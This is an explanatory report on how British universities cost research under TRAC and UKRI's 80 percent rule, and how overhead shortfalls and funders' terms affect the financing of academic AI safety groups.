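# Full economic costing, university deficits and the funding of AI safety research in British universities

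## Who pays for AI safety research in British universities

The full economic cost (fEC) of a research project at a British university is its calculated total cost to the university, made up of staff time, buildings, central services and a margin for future investment. Funders seldom pay all of it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, pays 80 percent of the eligible costs on a standard grant, under the policy set out in its *Research financial sustainability* (2025). The university pays the rest, and since 2023 many universities have had less money to do so. The same funding arrangement applies to a chemistry laboratory and to a group working on AI safety, which is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or aims their makers never intended.

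### What a safety group is

An academic AI safety group is usually a small team in one department, led by one or two principal investigators, who win the grants and are responsible for them. The Technical Safety & Governance (TSG) Lab in Oxford's engineering department has two principal investigators, two research fellows, four graduate students, three research assistants and a visitor. Some groups do little or no engineering. The University of Cambridge advertised for a *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)* and would accept a PhD in law, public policy, international relations or computer science.

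Members of a research group are paid from different sources. The university pays permanent academics whether or not they win a grant, and any grant covers a share of their time. A postdoc, meaning a researcher who already has a PhD, normally has a fixed-term contract that ends when the money does. King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow (technical AI safety)* (2026) advertises a post funded by Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The postdoc will work with an academic at King's, one of his PhD students and a professor at Northeastern University London. They will read the internal activity of large language models for signs of deception or other bad intent, with statistical guarantees on the result. The salary is between £45,031 and £63,350, and the contract runs to 31 October 2027, less than twenty months after the advertisement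 appeared. At Oxford, TSG Lab's *Vacancies* advertised a slightly longer contract, of two years, for a postdoc in AI and risk.

PhD students need funding that lasts longer than that. UKRI says in its explainer on *how we manage investment in research and innovation* that a typical research grant lasts two to four years and a typical studentship three to four, so a short grant cannot cover a whole PhD. Groups seek funding for students from separate schemes. UKRI pays for a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London, and Oxford has a programme of studentships in technical AI governance, which TSG Lab recommends particularly to overseas applicants worried about fees. Across all subjects, UKRI supports about a fifth of British doctoral students. The others rely on charities, companies, their universities or their own savings.

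A research group spends the most on salaries and stipends, followed by computing. For a group that trains or probes large models, the computing budget can determine which experiments are possible. Equipment and travel make up the rest of the direct costs, which are those that belong to one project. The group also uses offices, the library, and the university's legal and finance teams. The university charges projects for these as overhead, and much of the argument about grants is over who pays it.

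### The funders

UKRI includes seven research councils, which give grants for projects, and Research England, which funds English universities as institutions. The government has allocated UKRI £38.6 billion for the four financial years from April 2026. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) matters most to computer scientists. It has £292 million in 2026-27 for research that applicants propose themselves, and AI safety proposals compete for this money with proposals from the rest of engineering and the physical sciences.

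UKRI has also set aside about £1.6 billion over the four years for an AI programme, but little of it appears to be for safety research. In November 2026 UKRI (2026) announced 20 AI fellowships under the programme, worth more than £39 million and delivered by EPSRC. The fellows' projects include detecting neutrinos, designing proteins and reading a million handwritten wills. One project aims to make AI more trustworthy through work on the search for dark matter.

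The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models and gives grants to outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants*. An earlier scheme funded 20 projects on the risks AI poses to society's systems, and its recipients included researchers at Oxford, Imperial, Glasgow, Edinburgh and Ulster.

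The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body, separate from UKRI, that funds high-risk, high-reward research. Its budget will rise from £220 million a year to £400 million by 2029-30, according to *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* in Times Higher Education. ARIA has put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave. Nine British teams, two of them led from Oxford, won places in one part of the programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI had advanced faster than the agency projected, so the programme would concentrate on software tools and cybersecurity, and a planned second call in the part those nine teams had joined would not go ahead. Their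 existing projects will run to their scheduled end.

Foundations, including Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, are the main private source. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI offered two tiers of funding, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to $5 million, both for one to three years. Even the lower tier's $1 million maximum is five or six times a typical small government award. Companies that build AI also support some academic safety work with cash or computing.

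These sources can be combined in one fund, so the labels "public" and "philanthropic" are not always exact. The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include UKRI and ARIA, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million of the £27 million total, about a fifth. A British academic with one of these grants deals with a government institute and may be spending a company's money. The fund is also global. More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and the first 60 awards include projects at Yale, MIT and Stanford,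 so British universities received less than the full £27 million. Applications are closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* page describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects other academic grants.

A single researcher can also have a mix of funders. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who leads the Oxford Witt Lab, holds fellowships from the Royal Academy of Engineering and Schmidt Sciences and will soon begin an EPSRC fellowship, according to his University of Oxford staff profile, *Christian Schroeder de Witt*. The Academy is a charity, but some of the money it awards comes from government.

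### Dual support

Public money for research reaches British universities by two routes, which UKRI (2025) calls the dual support system. The research councils award grants for particular projects by competition, after other researchers have judged the proposals. Universities also receive a block grant, calculated by formula, for the institution as a whole. The system has both because, according to UKRI's *Our organisation* page, project grants can follow new ideas and national priorities, while block grants let a university plan for the long term and maintain the conditions that any project needs.

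A project grant is meant to cover part of a project's cost, with block funding and the university's other income covering the rest. When a research council pays 80 percent, the state is supposed to help with the other 20 percent through block funding, so the system is not designed to leave the university short.

In England the main block grant is quality-related research funding, or QR. Salter and Cohen (2025), in *Understanding universities' costs*, put QR at about £2 billion in 2023-24, about the same as the research councils' open project grants. For 2026-27 Research England (2026) set QR at £2,024 million. It allocates about £1,327 million of that according to the volume and quality of each university's research, as measured in the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment held every few years. Another £350 million goes towards supervising PhD students, £223 million is for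 universities with research funded by charities, and £116 million is for those with research funded by businesses. The small remainder supports research libraries.

The formula determines how much QR a university receives, but the university may spend it on any research, including research unlike the kind that earned it. It could, for example, put its charity-related QR into a new physics laboratory. This freedom makes QR valuable, as Salter and Cohen point out, but also hard to trace. Nobody outside a university can look up how much QR went to its AI safety group, and the group's leader may not know either. Research England has been piloting a programme to make the uses of such funding more visible.

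Block funding has not kept up with project funding. Grove (2025), in *Does the UK really need a dual-support system for research?*, reports that the value of the block grants has fallen significantly since 2010, as ministers preferred to put increases into projects that made a good story. In its 2025-26 allocations DSIT, the science department, held the balance at 64p of block funding for each £1 of project funding, which implies a wider count of project money than Salter and Cohen's. UKRI plans to raise core QR in line with expected inflation until 2030, which would stop the decline without reversing it. The ratio matters because each new project grant brings a shortfall. If project grants grow and the block grant does not, the university has to cover the gap from other income, and for most of the past decade it has used the surplus from teaching overseas students.

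QR exists only in England. The Scottish Funding Council, Medr in Wales and the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland each pay an equivalent block grant. UKRI's *QR funding and the REF* explainer notes that each body divides its budget according to its own national policies. The funding bodies in all four nations use the results of the Research Excellence Framework, but their budgets can change by different amounts. The Scottish Funding Council, for example, raised research and innovation funding by 8.1 percent for 2026-27. UKRI's project grants are open to universities across the United Kingdom, so a group in Edinburgh and a group in Oxford could hold identical EPSRC grants but receive different public funding towards the costs EPSRC does not cover.

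### Cost, payment and shortfall

The "size" of a grant may mean what the project costs the university, what the funder pays, or the difference, which the university covers. News of an award nearly always gives only the funder's payment, and readers can't work out the other two sums from that figure.

Suppose a two-year project has direct costs of £300,000 and overhead of £200,000, for a full economic cost of £500,000 (these figures are invented). A research council that pays 80 percent of the full economic cost gives £400,000, and the university pays the remaining £100,000. A foundation that pays all the direct costs and adds £30,000 towards overhead gives £330,000, and the university pays the remaining £170,000. The council's grant leaves the university with less to pay, even though the council covers 80 percent of the full economic cost and the foundation can truthfully say that it covers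 100 percent of the direct costs.

The example also shows why a researcher and a finance office may see the same grant differently. The foundation has paid for the postdoc, the computing and the conference travel, which is all the researcher's proposal asked for, but the finance office sees another £170,000 that must come from QR or from teaching. Each grant brings its own shortfall, so a university that wins twice as many grants on the same terms needs to contribute twice as much of its own money, which can worsen its finances.

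Much of the £170,000 represents buildings that already exist and staff the university already employs, rather than new spending. Part of it is a margin for investment that the university may never make. The amount the university would save by turning the grant down is harder to determine and depends on how the overhead was calculated.

### Two claims about safety groups

Two claims about British academic AI safety groups draw on this machinery. The first is that they depend on public money. The second is that they are cautious about philanthropic money, that is, grants from a foundation or donor for a stated research purpose and with conditions attached. The reasoning that joins university costing to both claims goes like this:

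1. Most grants pay less than the full economic cost of the project.
2. Philanthropic grants pay a smaller share of it than public grants do, because foundations limit what they will pay for overhead.
3. The university covers the shortfall from block funding and from surpluses on other activities.
4. Those surpluses have shrunk, so the university can cover less.
5. The university therefore steers its researchers towards the grants that leave the smallest shortfall, and safety groups end up living on public money and holding back from foundations.

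Funders' terms and universities' accounts can show how large the shortfalls are and what money is left to cover them, but not what a head of department does when a foundation offers to pay for three postdocs. A university might refuse the grant, ask the foundation for more overhead, or accept gladly because the postdocs will write good papers. The block grant could also cover some of the shortfall if the foundation's money counts towards the part of QR that is based on charity-funded research.

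The words "depend" and "cautious" in these claims are ambiguous. To "depend" on public money might mean that a group gets most of its income from public sources or, more strongly, that it would close without them. A group with one public fellowship and several foundation grants could get most of its income from foundations but still close without the fellowship, if the fellowship pays the leader's salary. The number of dependent groups also changes according to whether QR is included and whether a fund like the Alignment Project counts as public. "Cautious" might describe researchers who do not apply for grants or universities that decline grants their researchers have won, and the evidence for each would be quite different.

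Some of these claims could also be true while others are false. Groups could depend on public money merely because there is more of it, while taking every foundation grant they can get. They could also be wary of foundations for reasons unrelated to overhead, such as a donor's views on AI or the source of the donor's fortune. In that case, a foundation would not remove their caution by offering to pay the full economic cost.

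## How the full economic cost of a project is calculated

The shortfall on a grant depends on how the university calculates the project's cost as well as on the funder's terms. British universities calculate this cost with the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC), which grew out of a government review, begun in 1998, of the cost of research and other publicly funded activities. They have used TRAC for single projects since September 2005, according to Imperial College London's *Introduction to Costing and Pricing*. Before that, some funders added a fixed percentage of staff costs for overhead, as the University of Strathclyde's *Estates & indirect rates* explains. Under the rules in UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*, EPSRC now expects every university that applies for a grant to use TRAC.

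Imperial's researchers have to work out the full economic cost of every proposal, whoever the funder is, before they set a price, which can be higher or lower than the cost. They are not allowed to leave out an item just because they expect the funder to refuse it.

### Direct costs

UKRI uses the term "directly incurred" for costs that arise only because a project exists, such as a postdoc's pay, cloud computing bills and flights to conferences. The university charges these at the amount it actually spends, with records to prove it. According to UKRI's *fEC Grants Standard Terms and Conditions of Grant Guidance*, a postdoc who works on more than one project has to fill in timesheets covering all of their work, and a manager has to approve them within two months.

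Directly allocated costs are the project's share of resources that other projects also use, and universities charge for them based on estimates. The main one is usually the time of the lead academic, who estimates before applying how many hours the project will take. TRAC has a standard year of 1,650 hours (44 weeks of 37.5 hours), so 10 percent of an academic's time is 165 hours a year, or a little under four hours a week. At Imperial the estimate may include setting up the project, supervising its staff and writing the final report, but not drafting the proposal, refereeing papers, recruiting or teaching. Imperial then prices the hours at the average for a salary band rather than the academic's own salary.

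UKRI pays this estimate without asking for a record of the hours worked on the project, although it does seek assurance that each university's charges for academics' time balance overall. The project's calculated cost therefore stays the same even if an academic ends up working on it two days a week.

### Overhead and the rate per researcher

Estates costs are the costs of buildings, including repairs, cleaning, power, insurance, security and depreciation, which is the yearly fall in a building's recorded value. Indirect costs cover services that the whole university shares, such as finance, personnel and the library. UKRI classes estates costs as directly allocated, but universities charge estates and indirect costs in the same way, as a sum for each researcher. People sometimes call the two together "overheads" (University of Edinburgh, 2026).

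Indirect costs include the cost of preparing proposals and of making staff redundant, so UKRI does not let universities charge a grant directly for either. A successful grant therefore helps pay for applications that failed.

To find the sum for each researcher, the finance office starts with the whole university and works down:

1. It takes the year's spending from the published accounts and adds a margin for investment.
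2. It divides academics' pay among teaching, research, other activities and support, according to how they spend their time.
3. It divides the remaining costs using a suitable measure, known as a cost driver. Floor space might serve for buildings, and student numbers for student services.
4. It moves the support costs into teaching, research and other activities.
5. It divides the estates and indirect costs of research by the number of full-time researchers, counting two half-time researchers as one.

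Suppose a university assigns £100 million a year of estates and indirect costs to research and has 2,000 full-time researchers (these figures are invented). Its overhead rate is £50,000 per researcher a year. If 200 researchers leave and the costs stay the same, the rate rises to about £55,600. A university that cuts research posts faster than it cuts buildings and central services will therefore charge more overhead on each remaining post.

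The count of researchers includes the share of each academic's time spent on research, and PhD students count as fractions of a person. Imperial counts a student as 0.2 of a researcher for indirect costs and 0.5 for office space, according to Imperial College London's *What are the overhead rates?*. Space needs weighting too, because a square metre of laboratory costs more to run than a square metre of office, and the University of Oxford adjusts its floor areas by type of room.

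Most academics both teach and do research, and universities have to estimate how much time they spend on each because nobody logs the hours. Universities with good workload models, which record how many hours each academic should give to each duty, can use those. The others use surveys. According to Salter and Cohen, some survey all the relevant academics over a full year, once every three years, while others survey a representative sample every year. If academics overstate their research time, the university assigns more of its pay bill to research, which makes its research look more expensive. The overhead rate may hardly change, though, because the counted number of researchers rises along with any cost that the university allocates by staff time. Survey errors probably matter more for a university's reported loss on research than for the overhead on one project.

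### The margin for sustainability and investment

The spending in a university's accounts may be less than it needs to spend to sustain itself. Depreciation, for example, usually reflects a building's original cost rather than the cost of replacing it. TRAC therefore includes a margin for sustainability and investment (MSI). KPMG's *Review of technical aspects of the MSI calculation* (2025) explains that any organisation has to pay for its finance and keep some surplus to invest, or it will run down, so economists count that surplus as a cost. Regulators of water and energy companies do much the same when they set prices.

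The formula starts from earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as software). Universities adjust these earnings, for instance by leaving out capital grants. They then average them over six years:

Margin = (adjusted earnings in the last three years + forecast adjusted earnings in the next three years) ÷ 6

Full economic cost of the university = spending + margin

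Universities in England and Northern Ireland together spent £44,668 million in 2024-25, and a margin of £3,515 million brought their full economic cost to £48,184 million after rounding, according to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026). Their income was £46,038 million, so they had a surplus of £1,370 million in their accounts but a deficit of £2,146 million against full economic cost. The margin accounts for the whole difference. In a single project's budget, the margin appears only as part of the overhead rate.

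The formula is weak because it uses what a university earns, and expects to earn, to measure what it needs. A university with leaking roofs and poor earnings gets a small margin, although it may need investment more than most. If the six-year average is negative, the margin is set at zero, as happened at five institutions in 2024-25. The calculated cost of research at those five is lower than it would be at a richer university with identical laboratories. Optimistic forecasts raise the calculated cost. KPMG argues that it may be better to overstate the margin than to understate it, because too low a margin could lead universities to neglect buildings and stop research programmes. Overstating the margin is reasonable when planning for maintenance, but it tends to overstate the shortfall on a grant.

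Universities changed how they share out the margin in 2024-25. Until then they spread all of it over teaching, research and other activities in proportion to spending. More than 70 percent of the universities that gave KPMG data owned student halls, and the earnings from those halls affected the calculated cost of research. A university now calculates one margin for the whole institution and another for its student residences, subtracts the second from the first, and spreads the remainder over teaching, research and its other income-generating activities. If the residences' margin is larger than the whole university's, the university adds no margin to the cost of research.

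The change did not affect the total cost of all activities, but it reduced the calculated cost of research in England and Northern Ireland by £157 million, or 0.9 percent. Universities recovered 66.6 percent of the full economic cost of research in 2024-25, up from 65.8 percent the year before. The Office for Students estimates that the figure would have been 66.0 percent under the old method, so most of the increase came from the new method.

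### A two-year safety project

In an invented example, a safety group hires a full-time postdoc for 24 months, and the lead academic spends 10 percent of their time on the project. The project therefore has the equivalent of 1.1 full-time researchers, and the university charges £50,000 of overhead a year for each full-time researcher. The last column shows the same project with £200,000 more cloud computing.

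| Item | How the university charges it | Basic project | With more computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc, full time | Directly incurred | £110,000 | £110,000 |
| Lead academic, 10 percent | Directly allocated | £22,000 | £22,000 |
| Computing and travel | Directly incurred | £28,000 | £228,000 |
| **Direct costs** | | **£160,000** | **£360,000** |
| Overhead: 1.1 × £50,000 × 2 years | Estates and indirect | £110,000 | £110,000 |
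| **Full economic cost** | | **£270,000** | **£470,000** |

At Imperial, the lead academic controls the directly incurred budget, while the department keeps the money for overhead and academics' time. Under that arrangement, if a funder paid the full £270,000 cost of the basic project, the lead academic would control £138,000, about half.

The £50,000 rate is a low, round number. According to UKRI's *Funding assurance programme*, a quarter of universities across the sector have an indirect rate of £57,503 or less per researcher in 2025-26, and a quarter have one of £68,839 or more. For estates outside laboratories, the lower and upper quartiles are £7,328 and £11,707. The University of Cambridge has charged £58,495 in indirect costs and £7,251 in estates costs for an office-based researcher.

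| Rates | Overhead per researcher a year | Overhead on the basic project | Full economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rate | £50,000 | £110,000 | £270,000 |
| UKRI, lower quartiles | £64,831 | £143,000 | £303,000 |
| University of Cambridge | £65,746 | £145,000 | £305,000 |
| UKRI, upper quartiles | £80,546 | £177,000 | £337,000 |

Adding together the quartiles for different rates gives only a rough guide to what a cheap or expensive university would charge in total. Even so, a real university would probably cost this project at more than £300,000. The invented rate is closer to those of five years earlier, when the lower quartiles in UKRI's *TRAC Quartile Rates* (2021) added up to £51,320. Both quartiles for indirect costs have risen by about a quarter since then.

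The estates charge also depends on the department. Imperial charges its laboratory rate in every academic department except mathematics and the business school, so the rate applies even to a computer scientist who works at a desk. In UKRI's lower quartiles the laboratory rate is £14,642, twice the rate for other space. The difference would add £16,000 to the basic project, not including the technicians Imperial also charges for in those departments.

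### Charging for people and not for spending

The extra £200,000 of computing raises the full economic cost by £200,000 but leaves the overhead unchanged, because the number of researchers stays the same. Spending the £200,000 on more postdocs at the same pay would fund about 3.6 years of work and add £182,000 of overhead. Overhead is 41 percent of the full cost of the basic project and 23 percent of the full cost with the extra computing.

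This is sensible up to a point, because people need desks, payroll and a library, and a cloud contract does not. But a large contract does make some work for the university. UKRI's guidance requires universities to consult professional procurement staff on any contract above £25,000, and lawyers may need to read the terms. The university covers that work with a charge on every researcher, so theorists subsidise procurement for groups that mainly run large experiments on rented machines. The subsidy is unlikely to be large beside a £200,000 bill.

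Adding PhD students is another way to do more research with little extra overhead. At UKRI's lower-quartile rates and with Imperial's weights, a full-time student in an office would add about £15,000 of overhead a year, compared with nearly £65,000 for a postdoc. UKRI doesn't count students when it calculates the overhead on its own research grants.

### Hard cases

**Shared GPU clusters.** Research groups at a university may share a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train and run large models. Under Imperial's rules for shared facilities, how the cluster is costed depends on how the university classifies it. If the cluster is on an approved list, Imperial takes its costs out of the estates rate and charges each project for its use. If a project uses 10,000 hours at an invented rate of £2 an hour, its full economic cost rises by £20,000. The charge covers staff and maintenance but not replacing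 the cluster. This matters because the hardware dates quickly.

If the cluster is not on the list, its costs stay in the estates rate, and those 10,000 hours add nothing to the project's cost. Every project with researchers on site then helps to pay for the cluster, whether or not it uses GPUs. Imperial cannot also charge a research council for access, because the council has already paid through the estates rate. It may be able to charge a charity that does not pay estates costs. Research Councils UK, UKRI's predecessor, classed central computing services separately, as indirect costs. The same experiment can therefore have different full economic costs at two universities that own the same machines.

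Suppose the group gets its extra £200,000 worth of computing free on a national supercomputer. Imperial defines the full economic cost as the cost of all the resources a project needs, which taken literally would include the free computing. UKRI treats an outside partner's contribution as additional to the full economic cost, and asks the university to cost only the remaining resources. On UKRI's approach the project costs £270,000, but the same project would cost £470,000 if the group rented the computing. Comparing two safety groups' costs can therefore mislead if one of them has free access to a national supercomputer.

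UKRI lets research staff on a grant work from home or abroad permanently if the project and the university's policies allow it. The university may not then charge estates costs for them, but it may still charge indirect costs. At Cambridge's rates, a remote postdoc would save the project £7,251 a year in estates costs, a small part of the overhead, but the project would still be charged £58,495 in indirect costs. The indirect charge is defensible because a researcher at home still uses payroll, library subscriptions and the grants office.

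Some fellowships, including those from research councils and charities, cover all of an academic's time. If the lead academic of the basic project holds one, Imperial leaves their time out of the costing to avoid charging for it twice. This removes £22,000 in direct costs and £10,000 in overhead, reducing the full economic cost of the same work to £238,000. A visiting academic with no salary from the university adds overhead but no pay.

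### How reliable the figures are

The university can produce receipts or payroll records for £138,000 of the £270,000. The other £132,000 comes from the lead academic's estimate of their own time and from a rate the university calculated for all its research. The overhead is still a real cost, but the figure is only as accurate as the data on staff time, space and spending.

Not every university collects those data properly. The Office for Students reports that ten institutions filed action plans for 2024-25 to correct failures to meet TRAC's requirements, down from seventeen the year before. The UK figures cover about 150 institutions. Six of the ten had problems with time surveys or workload models, mostly because too few academics responded to the surveys or the models did not cover enough academics in time. Five had oversight that was too infrequent, and three had not reviewed their space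 data or cost drivers as required. Three reported reorganisations or a lack of expertise, and some relied on consultants or software suppliers to complete the return.

Ten is probably an underestimate. Some institutions admitted failures but filed no plan, and others filed plans without enough detail. The Office for Students also found discrepancies in how universities had applied the new margin, but it thinks these are unlikely to affect the national figures much. It does not name the ten institutions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has an AI safety group.

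Universities have a financial reason to calculate their costs correctly. A university that fails quality assurance cannot charge estates costs, according to UKRI's *Estates*, a page for applicants in physics and astronomy. For indirect costs, it can charge only the lower of a special rate and its own rate, according to the companion page, UKRI's *Indirect costs*. Universities with less than £3 million a year of publicly funded income can opt out of the stricter requirements, including those on time surveys, but they may then charge research councils no more than the lower-quartile rates.

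Salter and Cohen's critique, written at King's College London, is more serious because much of it applies even to universities that follow the rules. Universities can choose their own cost drivers and ways of collecting time data, so two with the same staff and buildings could arrive at different rates. Salter and Cohen describe the margin as one of the more contentious parts of TRAC, and they cite a 2021 KPMG review that found university staff generally did not understand the system. Academics who do not know what a time survey is for have little reason to fill it in carefully.

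The figures are also old by the time anyone uses them. Universities report their costs six months after the financial year ends and receive figures for comparison three months later. They then apply the resulting rates to future projects, and the University of Aberdeen's *TRAC Guidance* describes rates that last from February to the following January. UKRI's quartiles for 2025-26 come from spending in 2023-24, adjusted for two years of inflation. A two-year project costed in 2026 could easily run until 2029. Universities add a further allowance for inflation, but if pay or energy prices rise faster than they expect, the calculated cost will be too low.

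Salter and Cohen still think TRAC is worth having, because no other source covers the costs of so many British universities in a standard form. One of their complaints is that it gives too little detail. The published figures group research by type of funder, such as research councils or charities, and do not separate individual research councils. Nobody can look up what AI safety research, or even computer science, costs British universities as a whole.

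## Why UKRI pays 80 percent and universities recover less

A university applying for a research council grant puts the project's full economic cost in its application and expects UKRI to pay 80 percent. Ministers meant this rate, which dates from 2004, as a step towards paying nearly the full cost, but the research councils never raised it. In practice, universities recover about 70 percent.

### How the rate came to be 80 percent

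During the 1980s and 1990s universities undercut one another to win research contracts, as Corbyn recounts in *Cheques and balances* (2008). They neglected their buildings and equipment, and some ended up with leaking roofs and too few support staff. Research council grants paid direct costs and something towards overhead, which together covered only about 55 percent of the full economic cost, according to *UK research gets funding boost* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

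Sainsbury (2004), then the science minister, announced in a written statement to the House of Lords that the councils would instead pay a single percentage of the full economic cost on almost all project grants. The government gave them an extra £120 million a year to do so, rising to £200 million from 2007-08. The new system left out PhD students "for the time being". The rate would be 80 percent for grants that universities applied for from September 2005, and CORDIS reported a plan to reach 100 percent by the end of the decade.

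Ministers were more guarded in Parliament. Patricia Hewitt, the trade and industry secretary, said the councils should pay "close to 100 per cent" by the beginning of the next decade, "taking account of capital funding streams" (Hansard, 2004). Capital funding is money the government gives universities separately for buildings and equipment. Because it counted towards the total, the government could have kept its promise while the councils paid well under 100 percent of each grant's cost.

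In October 2007, after a government spending review, the research councils confirmed that they would keep paying 80 percent of full economic cost. Times Higher Education's *Fears as review fails to meet full research cost* (2007) quotes the chairman of Research Councils UK, who expected capital funding to bring the contribution to about 90 percent. But the government was replacing its main capital fund with a smaller one. Philip Harding, who chaired the university finance directors' group, correctly warned that 80 percent might become the norm.

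The main obstacle was cost. According to Corbyn, about three-quarters of the £1 billion increase in the science budget in 2007 was spent on paying the new rate, so most of the new money bought the same research at a higher price. One university finance manager told her that the councils had expected the average grant to rise by 20 to 25 percent, but at that university it had risen by 31 percent. Two councils said the new rate was partly to blame for their funding less research. The Royal Society, which had also begun paying 80 percent, funded 46 research fellowships in 2005 and 32 in 2008, although its spokesman said the new rate was only one reason.

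Policy then turned from paying more of the cost to reducing it. *The 5 per cent savings solution* (Morgan, 2010) reports that a review by Sir Bill Wakeham, a former vice-chancellor of Southampton, recommended that universities save 5 percent a year on the indirect costs of research for three years. The research councils then cut their payments for indirect costs by up to 6 percent, depending on how each university's rates had changed, as the University of Cambridge explained to its staff. In 2010 the coalition government fixed the science budget at £4.6 billion in cash terms (Olive, *How much is too much?*, 2017). Inflation then reduced its value, and paying a higher share of each project's cost would have meant fewer grants. Hillman, in *New test tubes or shiny buildings?*, recalls from his time in Whitehall that the Treasury caricatured full economic costing as buying test tubes instead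 of new buildings.

### What UKRI pays now

UKRI applies the 80 percent rate to each kind of cost, including salaries. For the two-year safety project in the earlier example, the costs divide as follows.

| Item | Full economic cost | UKRI pays | University finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | £110,000 | £88,000 | £22,000 |
| Lead academic | £22,000 | £17,600 | £4,400 |
| Computing and travel | £28,000 | £22,400 | £5,600 |
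| Overhead | £110,000 | £88,000 | £22,000 |
| **Total** | **£270,000** | **£216,000** | **£54,000** |

The university has to spend £138,000 on the postdoc, computing and travel. UKRI's £216,000 covers that and leaves £78,000 towards the overhead and the lead academic's time, which together cost £132,000.

Adding £200,000 of cloud computing to the project leaves the university worse off. UKRI pays £376,000 and the university covers the remaining £94,000. The postdoc, computing and travel cost £338,000, which leaves only £38,000 of UKRI's money towards the same £132,000. A finance office therefore has a reason to prefer a project that hires people to one that rents GPUs, even though UKRI pays 80 percent of both.

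Under UKRI's grant conditions, a university that accepts a grant agrees to cover the other 20 percent from its own resources. UKRI makes a few exceptions. It pays the full standard stipend and fees for a PhD student attached to a research grant. It also pays the full price of social surveys that a university contracts out, which could help an AI governance group studying public attitudes. Individual funding calls can set further exceptions. UKRI pays nothing for basic computing equipment or contingencies.

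Since 1 April 2025, UKRI has paid 80 percent of the cost of all equipment, except in certain infrastructure calls, awards for developing instruments, and work by partners in countries eligible for development aid. It also raised the price at which a single item counts as capital equipment, and so needs its own justification, from £10,000 to £25,000, so a GPU server costing £20,000 now counts as a consumable. According to UKRI's *Equipment*, funding calls published before that date keep the old thresholds, except that calls with no deadline use the new ones for later applications.

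The change in the rate made little difference to most computer scientists. EPSRC had been paying 80 percent of the cost of equipment worth between £10,000 and £400,000 since April 2021, according to University of Cambridge guidance. The equipment rules do not affect cloud computing, because groups rent it as a service.

### Why universities recover less than 80 percent

Universities in England and Northern Ireland recovered 69.8 percent of the full economic cost of research council work in 2024-25, up from 68.0 percent the year before, according to the Office for Students. The new way of sharing out the margin for investment probably accounts for some of the improvement. Research council work cost £3,644 million and brought in £2,544 million, a shortfall of £1,100 million. Universities had in effect agreed to pay 20 percent of the cost, which is £729 million. That agreement does not explain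 the other £371 million.

UKRI pays 80 percent of the cost that a university estimates in its application, while the 69.8 percent recovery rate comes from the TRAC returns that universities submit after each year ends. UKRI warns that this difference in method makes the two figures hard to compare. The "research councils" category in the returns also includes the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Royal Society of Edinburgh. Even so, the category's recovery rate has been between 69 and 74 percent for years, which is too far below 80 for a few unusual grants to explain.

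Universities recover 67 percent of the cost of all their research, including work that charities sponsor and work that universities pay for themselves. Commentators sometimes compare this rate with UKRI's 80 percent, which makes the gap look larger than it is. *What the white paper told us about the Government’s future plans*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, makes this comparison.

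If UKRI's £216,000 covered 69.8 percent of the safety project's cost, the project would have cost about £309,000. The university would have to find £93,000 instead of £54,000, because UKRI doesn't normally increase a grant when a project costs more than the university estimated.

UKRI commissioned the Innovation and Research Caucus, a group of academics that it funds, to study why cost recovery is low. *Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025) drew on interviews at 31 universities and research institutes in October and November 2024, mostly with heads of research offices, finance chiefs and pro-vice-chancellors. Almost all the interviewees raised the cost of equipment and facilities, the under-costing of staff time, and inflation. About half raised research administration, matched funding, and delays between award and delivery.

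Under-costing happens because academics believe that a cheap proposal is more likely to win. They often lower the estimate of their own time, because they have more control over it than over most of the budget. One interviewee was "slightly horrified" to find grants on which academics had put down 2 percent of their time. Suppose the lead academic on the safety project puts down 2 percent but works the full 10 percent. The academic's cost in the application falls from £22,000 to £4,400 and the overhead from £110,000 to £102,000. The total falls to £244,400, of which UKRI pays about £195,500. The project still costs £270,000, so the university recovers 72 percent. This one low estimate accounts for most of the gap between 80 percent and the national figure.

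Academics also resist charging the full cost of research facilities. An interviewee at one research-intensive university said very few of its facilities appeared in applications at full cost. Some facilities compete with others at the same university and keep their prices low to attract users. Where teaching and research share a building or a machine, the university may not know what the research share costs. Energy prices had also risen sharply since the budgets for many current projects were set.

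Vorley and colleagues interviewed mainly managers, who said academics believe that cheap proposals do better. The study did not test whether this is true, but the belief is enough to lower recovery. Academics have little reason to abandon it, because they get the grant while the university pays for the under-costing.

Matched funding is money or help in kind that a university adds to a proposal beyond the 20 percent it normally covers. Some funding calls require it, and in others applicants offer it to impress reviewers. Some of Vorley and colleagues' interviewees called it crucial to success, others called it irrelevant, and one compared the written justifications for it to works of fiction. If a university offers to pay £30,000 of the safety project's costs itself and asks UKRI for 80 percent of the remaining £240,000, it receives £192,000, or 71 percent of the full £270,000. HEPI's *From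 T to R revisited* (2020), which put recovery on UKRI grants at 72 percent, blamed the decline in recovery on UKRI's wish to get more money from universities through matched funding.

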